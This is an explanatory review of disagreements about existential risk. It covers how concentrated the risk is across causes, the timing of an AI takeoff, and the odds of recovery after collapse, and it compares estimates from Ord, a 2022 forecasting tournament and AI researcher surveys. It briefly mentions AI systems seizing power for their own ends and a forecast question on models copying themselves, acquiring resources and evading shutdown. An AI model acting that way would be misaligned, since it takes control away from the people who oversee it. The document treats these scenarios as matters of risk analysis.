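# Three open disagreements about existential risk: its spread across causes, the timing of an AI takeoff, and recovery after collapse

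## The three questions and what turns on them

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. Existential risk is the probability of such an event over a stated period, often the coming century. The causes researchers discuss most are advanced AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and natural events such as asteroid impacts. Over the past two decades, research on these dangers has grown, and more people and money have gone into reducing them.

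People who work on reducing existential risk disagree about where the effort should go. Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much weight the lives of future people deserve. But people who share values still choose very different work, often because they answer three factual questions differently. How concentrated is the risk in one or a few causes? When will AI progress take off? If civilisation collapsed, how likely is it that the survivors' descendants would rebuild it?

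### What the terms mean

The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, divides existential catastrophes into extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia, in which civilisation continues in a form with little or no value. Extinction, for example from an engineered virus that spread everywhere unnoticed and then killed everyone, counts as an existential catastrophe on any of the usual definitions. Dystopias are harder to identify, because people disagree about what humanity's potential consists of. The most common definition, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, refers to humanity's potential for "desirable future development". ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the research, reports criticism that most people worldwide would be unlikely to share Bostrom's view of what is desirable. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential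 catastrophe*, considers whether a more purely descriptive definition would be better.

A global catastrophe kills a large share of the world's people but need not be existential, and authors differ on how large that share must be. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of 10% of the world's population, which today is about 800 million people. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, so it meets the first threshold but not the second. A forecast of "global catastrophe" therefore means little unless its author gives the threshold. Some existential catastrophes would also not count as global ones. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* points out that some would involve no sudden spike in deaths or economic damage. One example might be a society that permanently gave up further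 progress and was content to do so.

Collapse means the worldwide loss of civilisation's critical systems, usually with the death of more than half the population. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez defines it more exactly as nearly all of the world's critical systems producing little or nothing for more than six months at the same time. These systems are industrial farming, water supply, electricity, transport, telecommunications and effective government. A nuclear war followed by years of failed harvests could cause this, but mass death alone might not. Rodriguez considers a pandemic that kills half of humanity but leaves roads, power lines and the climate intact, and strongly suspects that at least some regions would keep their systems running.

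Recovery means returning, after a collapse, to roughly today's level of technology. The survivors' descendants would have recovered once they again ran power grids, made fertiliser in factories and built computers, even if this took a thousand years. Rodriguez uses the same standard in a companion draft on technological stagnation, where the pessimistic starting point is a world of hunter-gatherers who must go through both the agricultural and the industrial revolution again. Other authors use different standards. *How long until recovery after collapse?*, part of an ongoing literature review on societal collapse, makes the time to recovery depend on how complex the society was to begin with, how much it lost and how much it has to regain. Two people who agree about all the facts can still give different odds of recovery if one means reaching the level of a farming village and the other means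 being able to run a semiconductor plant.

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human experts to far exceeding them. If AI systems could do the work of a good research team, and three years later routinely solved problems that no human team could, the takeoff would have lasted three years. A takeoff's speed is separate from its date. AI research could stall for decades and then produce a superintelligence within a month, which would be a late but very fast takeoff.

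Definitions of takeoff also differ in their endpoints. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* measures from human-level AI to superintelligence. Tom Davidson's report, published by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, measures from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. Davidson's interval ends about where Bostrom's begins, so two forecasters who both expect "a three-year takeoff" may mean different periods. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) uses named milestones, including an "automated coder", which fully automates programming, and superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

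### Where the questions come from

Two lists from the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, describe these questions as open. The earlier list, *Eight high-level uncertainties about global catastrophic and existential risk* (Rozendal, 2019), includes the timing of different dangers relative to one another, the probability of recovery after a collapse, and the quality of the society that would result. Rozendal wrote that there was too little research on recovery to justify confidence in any answer, and that giving one probability of recovery for all collapses made no sense because the kind of disaster affects the conditions survivors face.

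The longer list comes from Michael Aird's *Crucial questions for longtermists* (2020), written for the research group Convergence Analysis. Longtermists hold that improving the long-term future is among the most important things anyone can do. Aird assumed this, mostly left moral questions aside, and collected questions about strategy.

Most of the questions on Aird's list had to meet one of three conditions: longtermists hold different beliefs about the question, and those beliefs explicitly influence their choices; some longtermists think that learning more about it would change what they do; or some have not noticed the question, and noticing it might change what they do. Aird left out questions on which all longtermists agree, however important the answer. Aird also moved most questions about natural dangers to a separate collection, for questions that seemed less important or where it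 was unclear that disagreement led to different strategies. This filter is sensible, because two people who differ only over whether the risk from asteroids is one in a hundred thousand or one in a million will probably still support the same projects.

Aird's list explicitly includes the timing of AI and the odds of recovery. Under AI, Aird asked what the timeline of developments will be and how discontinuous progress will be before and after human-level AI. Under collapse, Aird asked how likely each of five outcomes would be: extinction, permanent stagnation, repeated collapse, a "scarred" recovery that leaves humanity's long-term prospects worse, and full recovery. Neither list has a separate entry for concentration. Aird instead asked how high the existential risk is from each cause, such as AI, engineered pandemics and climate change, and comparing the answers raises the question of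 concentration.

*Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse*, a proposal for a research project, gives some direct testimony that recovery passes Aird's test. It reports that people's views on the odds of recovery already seem to decide whether much funding and skilled labour goes into work on collapse or into something else.

### How the pieces fit together

Some simple accounting connects the three questions. Take one cause, such as nuclear war, and one period, such as the next hundred years. Four probabilities matter:

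- *h*, the chance that a disaster of this kind happens on a global scale during the period;
- *d*, the chance that the disaster, if it happens, kills everyone directly;
- *k*, the chance that the disaster, if it happens, leaves survivors but causes a collapse;
- *r*, the chance of recovery after such a collapse.

The cause's contribution to existential risk, *x*, is then

*x* = *h* × [*d* + *k* × (1 − *r*)]

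In words, it is the chance that the disaster happens, multiplied by the sum of the chance that it kills everyone directly and the chance that it causes a collapse from which there is no recovery. For recovery, the survivors must not die out, and their descendants must rebuild. So *r* is the chance of survival multiplied by the chance of rebuilding given survival, and a low value for either makes *r* low.

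The formula is close to one that Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg use for extinction alone in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). They write the probability of extinction from a given risk as *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*, where *c* is the chance that a catastrophe starts, *g* the chance that it grows to a global scale, and *e* the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Their *c* × *g* corresponds to *h*, and their *e* roughly to everything inside the square brackets. Because the three factors multiply, halving any one of them halves *p*. They conclude that someone with limited money should look for the factor that is cheapest to halve, rather than simply the one that falls by the most percentage points. For a large asteroid, *g* is close to 1 and almost impossible to lower, since the damage is global before anyone can respond, so the money should go into deflecting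 asteroids beforehand or securing food for afterwards.

Splitting their last factor into *d* and *k* × (1 − *r*) shows that the odds of recovery matter much more for disasters that would probably leave survivors than for those that would probably kill everyone. In an invented example, a disaster has a 10% chance of happening. If it happens, it has a 1% chance of killing everyone directly and a 20% chance of causing a collapse. Its contribution to existential risk is 0.3% if the chance of recovery is 90%, and 1.1%, nearly four times as much, if the chance of recovery is only 50%. If the disaster instead had a 50% chance of killing everyone directly, the same fall in the odds of recovery would raise its contribution only from 5.2% to 6%.

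Risk is concentrated if one cause's *x* makes up most of the sum across all causes. In Ord's estimates, AI accounts for more than half of the total. Adding the risks works well only when they are small, because humanity can go extinct only once. If a pandemic had a 90% chance of killing everyone in the next ten years, and AI had a 90% chance of doing so in the twenty years after that, the combined risk would be 99%, and AI would account for only 9 percentage points of it.

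Timing matters because an earlier danger reduces the share of the risk left for a later one. This effect is modest when the figures are less extreme. In Rozendal's example, a 10% chance of catastrophe from climate change before 2050 would lower the existential risk from AI after 2050 by only a tenth.

The date of an AI takeoff matters more through its effect on *h*, the chance that the other disasters happen at all. A takeoff could end humanity's prospects outright if it went badly, or might produce the means to control pandemics, wars and most other threats if it went well, so the other dangers matter mainly in the years before it. A disaster with a steady chance of 0.1% a year has about a 1% chance of striking within ten years and about a 5% chance within fifty, so moving the takeoff from ten years away to fifty makes that disaster about five times as likely to come first. This reasoning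 assumes that a takeoff would either end humanity's prospects or bring the other threats under control, but it might do neither. One of the routes to disaster ÓhÉigeartaigh lists is that AI could advance other sciences, such as biology, faster than governments can keep up, in which case *h* for an engineered pandemic would rise with the takeoff.

The formula has no term for a permanent dystopia, which is neither a direct extinction nor a collapse. The easiest remedy is to count it in *d*, as another outcome that is final from the start. The formula also treats each cause as a separate event, though one disaster can weaken the defences against the next. And *r* covers only the return of technology, so a rebuilt society with much worse prospects than the present one would still count as a full recovery.

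### What people with different answers tend to do

Someone who thinks AI carries most of the risk will tend to work on AI safety or AI policy, while someone who sees the risk as spread out will put more effort into preventing pandemics and nuclear war, or into measures that help against many dangers at once, such as better international cooperation. An early takeoff favours work that produces results within a few years, on the AI systems and institutions that already exist. A late one makes slower work worthwhile, such as training researchers, and gives more reason to guard against wars and pandemics in the meantime. On recovery, Rozendal observed that much of the case for concentrating on emerging technologies rests on the belief that humanity would very probably rebuild after a collapse, so that only dangers that could kill everyone deserve special attention. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues,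 who call the likelihood of a permanent loss of civilisation an open and important question, similarly argue that if large-scale destruction hardly changes the chance of eventual extinction, the priority is the risks that can get past humanity's resilience in some other way. If a collapse would probably be permanent, resilience becomes especially important, which is a reason to work on emergency food supplies, shelters, preserving practical knowledge, and preventing the wars that could cause a collapse.

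## Estimates of existential risk by cause

Very few people have published figures for all the major causes of existential risk. The two fullest sets are the philosopher Toby Ord's personal estimates in *The precipice* and the median answers of experts and superforecasters in a 2022 forecasting tournament. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts, usually on questions that resolve within about two years.

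Ord estimated the chance of any existential catastrophe, not only extinction. The tournament's organisers asked separately about extinction and about disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity. The tournament's extinction figures should therefore be somewhat lower than Ord's, even where Ord and the forecasters agree about the facts.

### Ord's table

Ord's figures cover roughly the hundred years to 2120. The last column, which is not Ord's, gives each row as a share of the sum of all the rows.

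| Cause | Ord's odds | As a percentage | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% | 52.7% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | 17.6% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | 17.6% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% | 10.5% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
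| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0005% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% | close to zero |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** | **17%** | |

The estimates for the individual causes add up to 19%, slightly more than Ord's total, because addition double-counts cases in which two catastrophes occur. If the causes are independent, the combined chance is 17.8%, which rounds to 1 in 6.

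Ord explained the AI figure in an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He multiplied two guesses, a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity within the century and a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future if they do. The estimate therefore depends partly on his view of timing. Someone who accepts the 20% but is sure that such a system will arrive this century should put AI at 20%, which would raise its share of the sum from 53% to 69%.

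The scope of the AI line is less clear. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird points out that Ord mostly discusses a system that seizes power for its own ends, but also mentions a slow handover of decisions to AI and people deliberately misusing powerful systems. Ord does not specify whether the 10% includes these last two. Aird suspects that several kinds of AI disaster contribute substantially, in which case the full risk from AI could be higher than the table's 10%.

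The "other" line covers dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. The "unforeseen" line covers dangers nobody has identified yet. Together they make up 28% of the sum, more than engineered pandemics and far more than nuclear war. Aird found these estimates surprisingly high compared with the rest. The five dangers under "other" average 0.4% each, four times Ord's figure for nuclear war, yet they get much less attention. Aird also doubted that "other environmental damage", which includes overpopulation and the loss of biodiversity, is as dangerous as nuclear war, but did not claim to have an argument for this.

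Ord asked readers to take only the order of magnitude seriously, and wrote that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". An error of that size in the AI estimate alone would change how concentrated the risk is. AI's share would fall to 27%, level with engineered pandemics, if the estimate were three times too high, and rise to 77% if it were three times too low. Aird thought a factor of 3 was too narrow a range for most of these risks. Ord's figures assume that humanity will make a serious effort to reduce the dangers, and Ord thought the total would be about twice as high without one.

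Ord returned to four of the risks in a 2024 lecture, *The Precipice Revisited*, which describes how each had changed but gives no new table. Ord thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because the worst emissions paths and the most extreme estimates of warming had become less likely. Nuclear risk had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, with a new arms race likely and much less funding for work on arms control. Developments on pandemics were mixed, because Covid exposed weak institutions but scientists produced vaccines far faster than experts had thought possible. On AI, Ord noted that language models were less like the power-seeking agents described in the book, but that competition between the companies building them had become fiercer.

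The revisions to the climate and nuclear war estimates hardly change how concentrated the risk is. Doubling Ord's nuclear figure and halving his climate figure leaves AI's share at 53%.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk more generally. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in a journal article, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025).

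Participants went through four stages. They first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. Later they joined teams, argued over the forecasts, and compiled the strongest arguments on each side into a shared document. The main median forecasts come from the final stage, after participants had read and answered one another's arguments.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so the organisers used "reciprocal scoring" for the long-run questions. Participants also predicted the other participants' answers, and those who did this best scored highest. The organisers also gave prizes for good written reasoning.

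As Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the organisers treated pandemics differently because they worried that open discussion of how a pathogen might kill everyone could spread dangerous ideas. They put the pandemic questions in short surveys before and after the tournament and did not ask for reasons. Only seven biorisk experts completed the later survey, so one or two people could have moved the expert medians for pathogens considerably.

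The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than 10% of people within five years, and extinction as one that left fewer than 5,000 alive. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

The next table divides these estimates by cause, with Ord's figures for comparison. The superforecaster figures come from Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. The expert columns show AI experts' estimates for AI, nuclear experts' estimates for nuclear weapons and biorisk experts' estimates for pathogens.

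| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100: superforecasters | Catastrophe by 2100: experts | Extinction by 2100: superforecasters | Extinction by 2100: experts | Existential catastrophe by 2120: Ord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
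| Other natural causes | 0.05% | – | 0.0043% | – | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% | 17% |

Ord rates AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, the superforecasters about 5 times, and the tournament's experts 5.5 times. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute write that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risks, with each roughly ten times the next. Their claim is about right for the ratio of nuclear to natural risk, but wrong for the ratio of AI to nuclear risk.

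Ord and the superforecasters give similar estimates for nuclear war itself, at 0.1% and 0.074% respectively. They disagree much more about newer technologies. Ord's estimate is 26 times theirs for AI and more than 300 times theirs for engineered pandemics. Some of this gap could exist because Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters estimate the risk of extinction. An AI that took permanent control, for example, might leave many people alive. This difference in definition seems much less likely to explain a factor of 300 for pandemics.

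The leading cause also depends on how bad a disaster has to be to count. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was five times as likely to kill nearly everyone. Dividing their median estimates for extinction by those for catastrophe suggests they expected roughly 18% of AI catastrophes, 2% of nuclear catastrophes and 1% of engineered-pathogen catastrophes to end in extinction. Many participants thought people in remote places would survive a nuclear war.

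The superforecasters' ranking of causes also depends on the date. They put the risk of extinction by 2030 at 0.001% from nuclear weapons and 0.0001% from AI, but the risk by 2050 at 0.01% from nuclear weapons and 0.03% from AI. So their extinction risk is concentrated in AI only over periods long enough for much more capable systems to arrive.

In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction from AI on the assumption that by 2070 cheap AI could fully substitute for human labour, or had transformed the world just as profoundly. Under this assumption, the median estimate of that risk by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts.

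Superforecasters' median estimate of the risk from AI was 0.38%, but they gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. They gave nuclear risk the largest share only when dividing $50 billion in an imagined world with no existing efforts to reduce the risks.

### How concentrated the risk is

A convenient measure is the effective number of causes. Take each cause's share of the total risk, square the shares, add up the squares, and divide one by the result:

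*N* = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …)

*N* is 1 if one cause accounts for all the risk, and 4 if four causes account for a quarter each. If one accounts for 70% and three others for 10% each, *N* is about 1.9, because squaring the shares gives large ones most of the weight.

None of the forecasters published each cause's share of the risk. The shares below are calculated by dividing the estimate for each cause by the sum of the estimates for all the listed causes.

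| Set of estimates | Outcome | Largest cause and its share | Effective number of causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, all lines | Existential catastrophe | AI, 53% | 2.9 |
| Ord, only the tournament's five causes | Existential catastrophe | AI, 74% | 1.6 |
| Superforecasters | Extinction | AI, 81% | 1.5 |
| Experts | Extinction | AI, 66% | 2.0 |
| Superforecasters | Catastrophe | Nuclear weapons, 50% | 2.9 |
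| Experts | Catastrophe | AI, 50% | 2.6 |

Ord's estimates and the superforecasters' are almost equally concentrated across the same five causes, although Ord's total is many times higher. Ord ranks engineered pandemics second, with a quarter of the five-cause total, whereas the superforecasters rank nuclear weapons second, with 16%, and put engineered pathogens at only 2%. People who accept either set of estimates have a similar reason to work on AI, but if they wanted to work on something else, their choice would depend on which set they accept.

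The tournament's effective numbers need more caution than Ord's, because medians for separate causes need not add up to the median total. Suppose three forecasters each see a 3% risk, but one puts all of it on AI, one on pandemics and one on nuclear war. The answers for each cause are 3%, 0% and 0%, so the medians add up to zero, although everyone's total is 3%. The sum can also be too high. If each forecaster splits a 4% risk evenly between two of the three causes, and each leaves out a different one, the answers for each cause are 2%, 2% and 0%. The medians then add up to 6%, although everyone's total is 4%.

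The tournament's estimates may contain both errors. The superforecasters' extinction medians add up to 0.47%, less than half their 1% total. The experts' catastrophe medians add up to nearly 24%, more than their 20% total, but each cause's median came from a different group of specialists. The organisers asked about total risk separately, so participants could include dangers that had no question of their own. Participants may also have counted a war started by an AI system under both AI and nuclear weapons.

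Measured against the superforecasters' 1% total, AI's share of extinction risk is 38% rather than 81%. Their effective number of causes is 2.3 if the unexplained half of that total belongs to one unnamed cause, and 6.7 if it is spread over a great many tiny ones. Ord's estimate is much less sensitive to how the unnamed risk is divided, because it lists unnamed dangers separately. Splitting them into many tiny causes raises his effective number only from 2.9 to 3.2.

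It would be better to calculate each person's shares first and then take the median. The tournament also gives some reason to expect shares to vary less between people than levels of risk do, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons too.

### Whether AI's share has grown

Aird's public *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020) collects many earlier estimates, converts each to a percentage and notes what it measures. Aird warned that the estimates are unlikely to be very independent, because many of the estimators had probably seen one another's figures. Some estimates were also quite casual. The AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that failure to align AI lowers the expected value of the future by about 10%, and added, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number."

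The oldest estimates in the database that cover several causes come from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, whose participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median estimates were 19% for the total, 5% each for AI and for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 2% for the worst engineered pandemic, and 1% for nuclear wars. Across the seven entries Aird lists, AI's share is 37% and the effective number of causes is 3.3. Forecasters have since become much less worried about nanotechnology, or at least no longer list it separately. Ord, for example, includes it under "other".

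Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong's 2015 estimates for the Global Challenges Foundation are less useful for this comparison. Pamlin and Armstrong counted both extinction and a collapse without recovery, and put the risk at 0 to 10% for AI, 0.01% for climate change and 0.005% for nuclear war. AI's share of the total risk could therefore be anything from none to almost all.

Existential risk can be low in total and still be highly concentrated in a few causes. James Fodor, who criticised Ord's figures as far too high, put the existential risk from unaligned AI at 0.05% over the next century and the extinction risk from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%. These figures are for different outcomes, but the first is 250 times the second, whereas Ord's estimate for AI is only three times his estimate for engineered pandemics.

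Surveys of AI researchers provide a longer series of estimates for AI alone. In 2017 the median researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level machine intelligence would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as extinction. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question had no time limit, and its wording is closer to existential catastrophe than to extinction. The median answer was again 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

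Some more recent figures are much higher, but they come from people with a particular interest in the subject. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects statements by current and former researchers at leading AI companies. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience's average estimate was 50.5% on a question adapted from the 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the difference from the survey to who chose to attend.

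Kauk also put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%. This adds little evidence, since the models were probably trained on published estimates like Ord's. References to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities appeared in 18% of their explanations.

One can replace the AI figure in Ord's table with another estimate of AI risk and leave his figures for the other causes unchanged. With the researchers' median of 5%, AI's share is 36% and the effective number of causes is 3.8. With Irving's 50%, the share is 85% and the effective number is 1.4. Much of the disagreement about concentration therefore comes from disagreement about how large the AI risk is.

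The best recent evidence on several causes together comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, not about extinction. Respondents considered a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it at least matches the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. In the rapid scenario, the median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause was 15%.

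The institute then calculated AI's share of the risk separately for each respondent, which avoids the problem with adding medians. The median share among experts was about 30% if progress is slow and 67% if it is rapid. Experts who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every path to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war as substantial risks separate from AI. Part of the disagreement is about how to classify risks that involve both. If terrorists use an AI system to design a virus, one forecaster may count the deaths under AI and another under engineered pandemics.

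AI's share seems to have grown since 2008, when nanotechnology weapons ranked equal with it. Growth since 2020 is harder to establish. For catastrophes of the same size, the expert medians from the 2022 tournament imply an AI share of about 60%, which is within the 2026 range of 30% to 67%. However, the experts were different people, and the 2022 figure divides one median by another. The superforecasters' 2022 medians imply about 24%. That may now be too low, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that both experts and superforecasters in the tournament had underestimated AI progress by mid-2025, and faster progress sharply raised the experts' AI share in 2026.

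## Why forecasters disagree and how far to trust them

By the end of the 2022 tournament, the AI experts still thought extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The groups agreed much more closely on questions with past data. Both put the risk of extinction by 2100 from natural events such as asteroid impacts at about 0.004%. Scott Alexander points out in *The Extinction Tournament*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that they also gave similar forecasts for global warming and for how often the World Health Organization would declare emergencies. The groups disagreed about global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI catastrophe, which have no precedent and account for nearly all of the estimated risk.

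### Four months of argument

Despite the cash prizes for good arguments, the Forecasting Research Institute found that few people changed their minds, even among the most active. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 did fall, from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points about halved, but the experts' estimate was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

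Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, thought the experts might have shifted in reaction to the news, since AI safety was getting more attention at the time. Karger put little weight on the shift's statistical significance (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

In their journal article, Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, because they had little risk of being proved embarrassingly wrong about such distant dates. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only for the long run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts. The overestimates fit this explanation well, but the extreme forecasts are weaker evidence for it, because someone who expects AI progress to compound would also give ordinary forecasts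 for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

Several participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback. Another wanted calls instead of comment threads. In an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, complained that the organisers had spread the debate over 59 questions. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. The quality of the arguments also varied. Karger remembered an expert who based a forecast on Ord's book, and a superforecaster who replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence.

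More time would probably not have closed the gap. In a follow-up project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. At the start, the concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. They each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Rodriguez and Harris report Karger's view that by the end the participants understood one another's arguments but had barely converged.

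The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change their minds. They expected the best of these to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. One question was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. That conclusion would have raised the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they thought it had only about a 1% chance of happening.

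The two groups agreed on more than their risk estimates for 2100 suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause either extinction or a loss of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether the danger comes this century or later, and a sceptic's low estimate for 2100 does not mean that AI is a small part of the longer-term risk.

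The groups' remaining disagreement is also more about the size of the extinction risk than about how it is spread across causes, since AI accounts for most of the risk in both groups' final medians.

### Why people who fear one disaster fear the others

Forecasters tend to rate all the risks high or all of them low, which helps to explain why the two groups differ less on each cause's share of the risk than on the total. Suppose one forecaster puts AI at 4% and pandemics at 1%, and another puts them at 0.4% and 0.1%. The first forecaster's estimates are ten times as high, but both forecasters attribute 80% of the combined risk to AI.

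However, the correlation does not guarantee that people agree about AI's share of the risk. If one person instead forecast 9% for AI and 1% for the other cause, and a second person forecast 0.3% and 0.2%, the first would still give the higher estimate for both causes. But AI's share would be 90% for the first person and 60% for the second.

A correlation between forecasters' estimates for two disasters also doesn't show that they think the disasters are linked. Someone might think that nuclear wars and pandemics are unrelated and still rate both as likely. To learn whether forecasters expect one disaster to make another more likely, the organisers would have had to ask for the chance of a pandemic given that a nuclear war had occurred.

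Karger suggested that the pattern may arise because people differ in how fragile they think the world is, or simply in how optimistic they are, but did not think the results could separate the two. Karger also suggested that some people may expect AI to increase the danger from pathogens and nuclear weapons, in which case AI's calculated share of the risk is too low.

People may simply use small numbers differently. One person may write 1% for "very unlikely" where another writes 0.01%, and this alone would make people who give higher estimates for one cause tend to give higher estimates for the others.

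### Percentages and odds

A survey of the public suggests that this problem could be very large. The institute asked several hundred people recruited online to estimate the same risks as percentages. Their median estimates by 2100 were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI, which fell between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians. The institute then asked the same people again, but showed them about ten known probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had them answer in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for all causes and 1 in 30 million for AI, both drops of nearly six orders of magnitude.

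The survey changed both the format and the list of examples, so it cannot show which mattered. One commenter on the announcement thought that percentages draw people towards answers between 1% and 99%, while odds remind them of lotteries. Another suspected that the examples made the difference and offered a small bet on it. They proposed testing this by giving some people very unlikely examples as percentages, and others fairly common events as odds.

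The lower figures are not necessarily better. When the institute ran the survey again without the least likely examples, several people chose the lowest number on the new list. They may have had no particular probability in mind and only wanted to say that the risk was tiny. Examples can also improve an estimate by raising it. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez raised this to 1 in 70,000, closer to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000.

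An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be smaller among experts and superforecasters, because most of the experts had already formed views on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The person who had raised the problem agreed but said a much smaller effect would still matter. If the odds format lowered the superforecasters' AI estimate by three orders of magnitude instead of six, it would go from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000. When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the institute had not yet run the test on either group.

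Asking for odds instead of percentages changes how concentrated the risk appears only if it changes some estimates by a larger factor than others. In the public survey, estimates were far lower when people used odds, but the AI median was a similar share of the median for all causes in both formats, 40% with percentages and 50% with odds. But forecasters who know the data on asteroids would presumably give much the same estimate of that risk in either format. If odds lowered the superforecasters' AI estimate a thousandfold and left their estimate for natural events unchanged, AI would drop from nearly 90 times the natural risk to less than a tenth of it.

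### Predicting other people's forecasts

Some evidence suggests that reciprocal scoring, the tournament's system of rewarding people for predicting one another's answers, works for questions with known answers. Karger described an experiment that divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups. One group had no incentive to be accurate, one earned money for accuracy, and one earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid one.

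In the tournament, the participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates for every risk. Hadshar compares the AI estimates of the top fifth with those of the whole group:

| Group and outcome by 2100 | Whole group | Top fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| Superforecasters, AI extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% |
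| AI experts, AI catastrophe | 12% | 3% |
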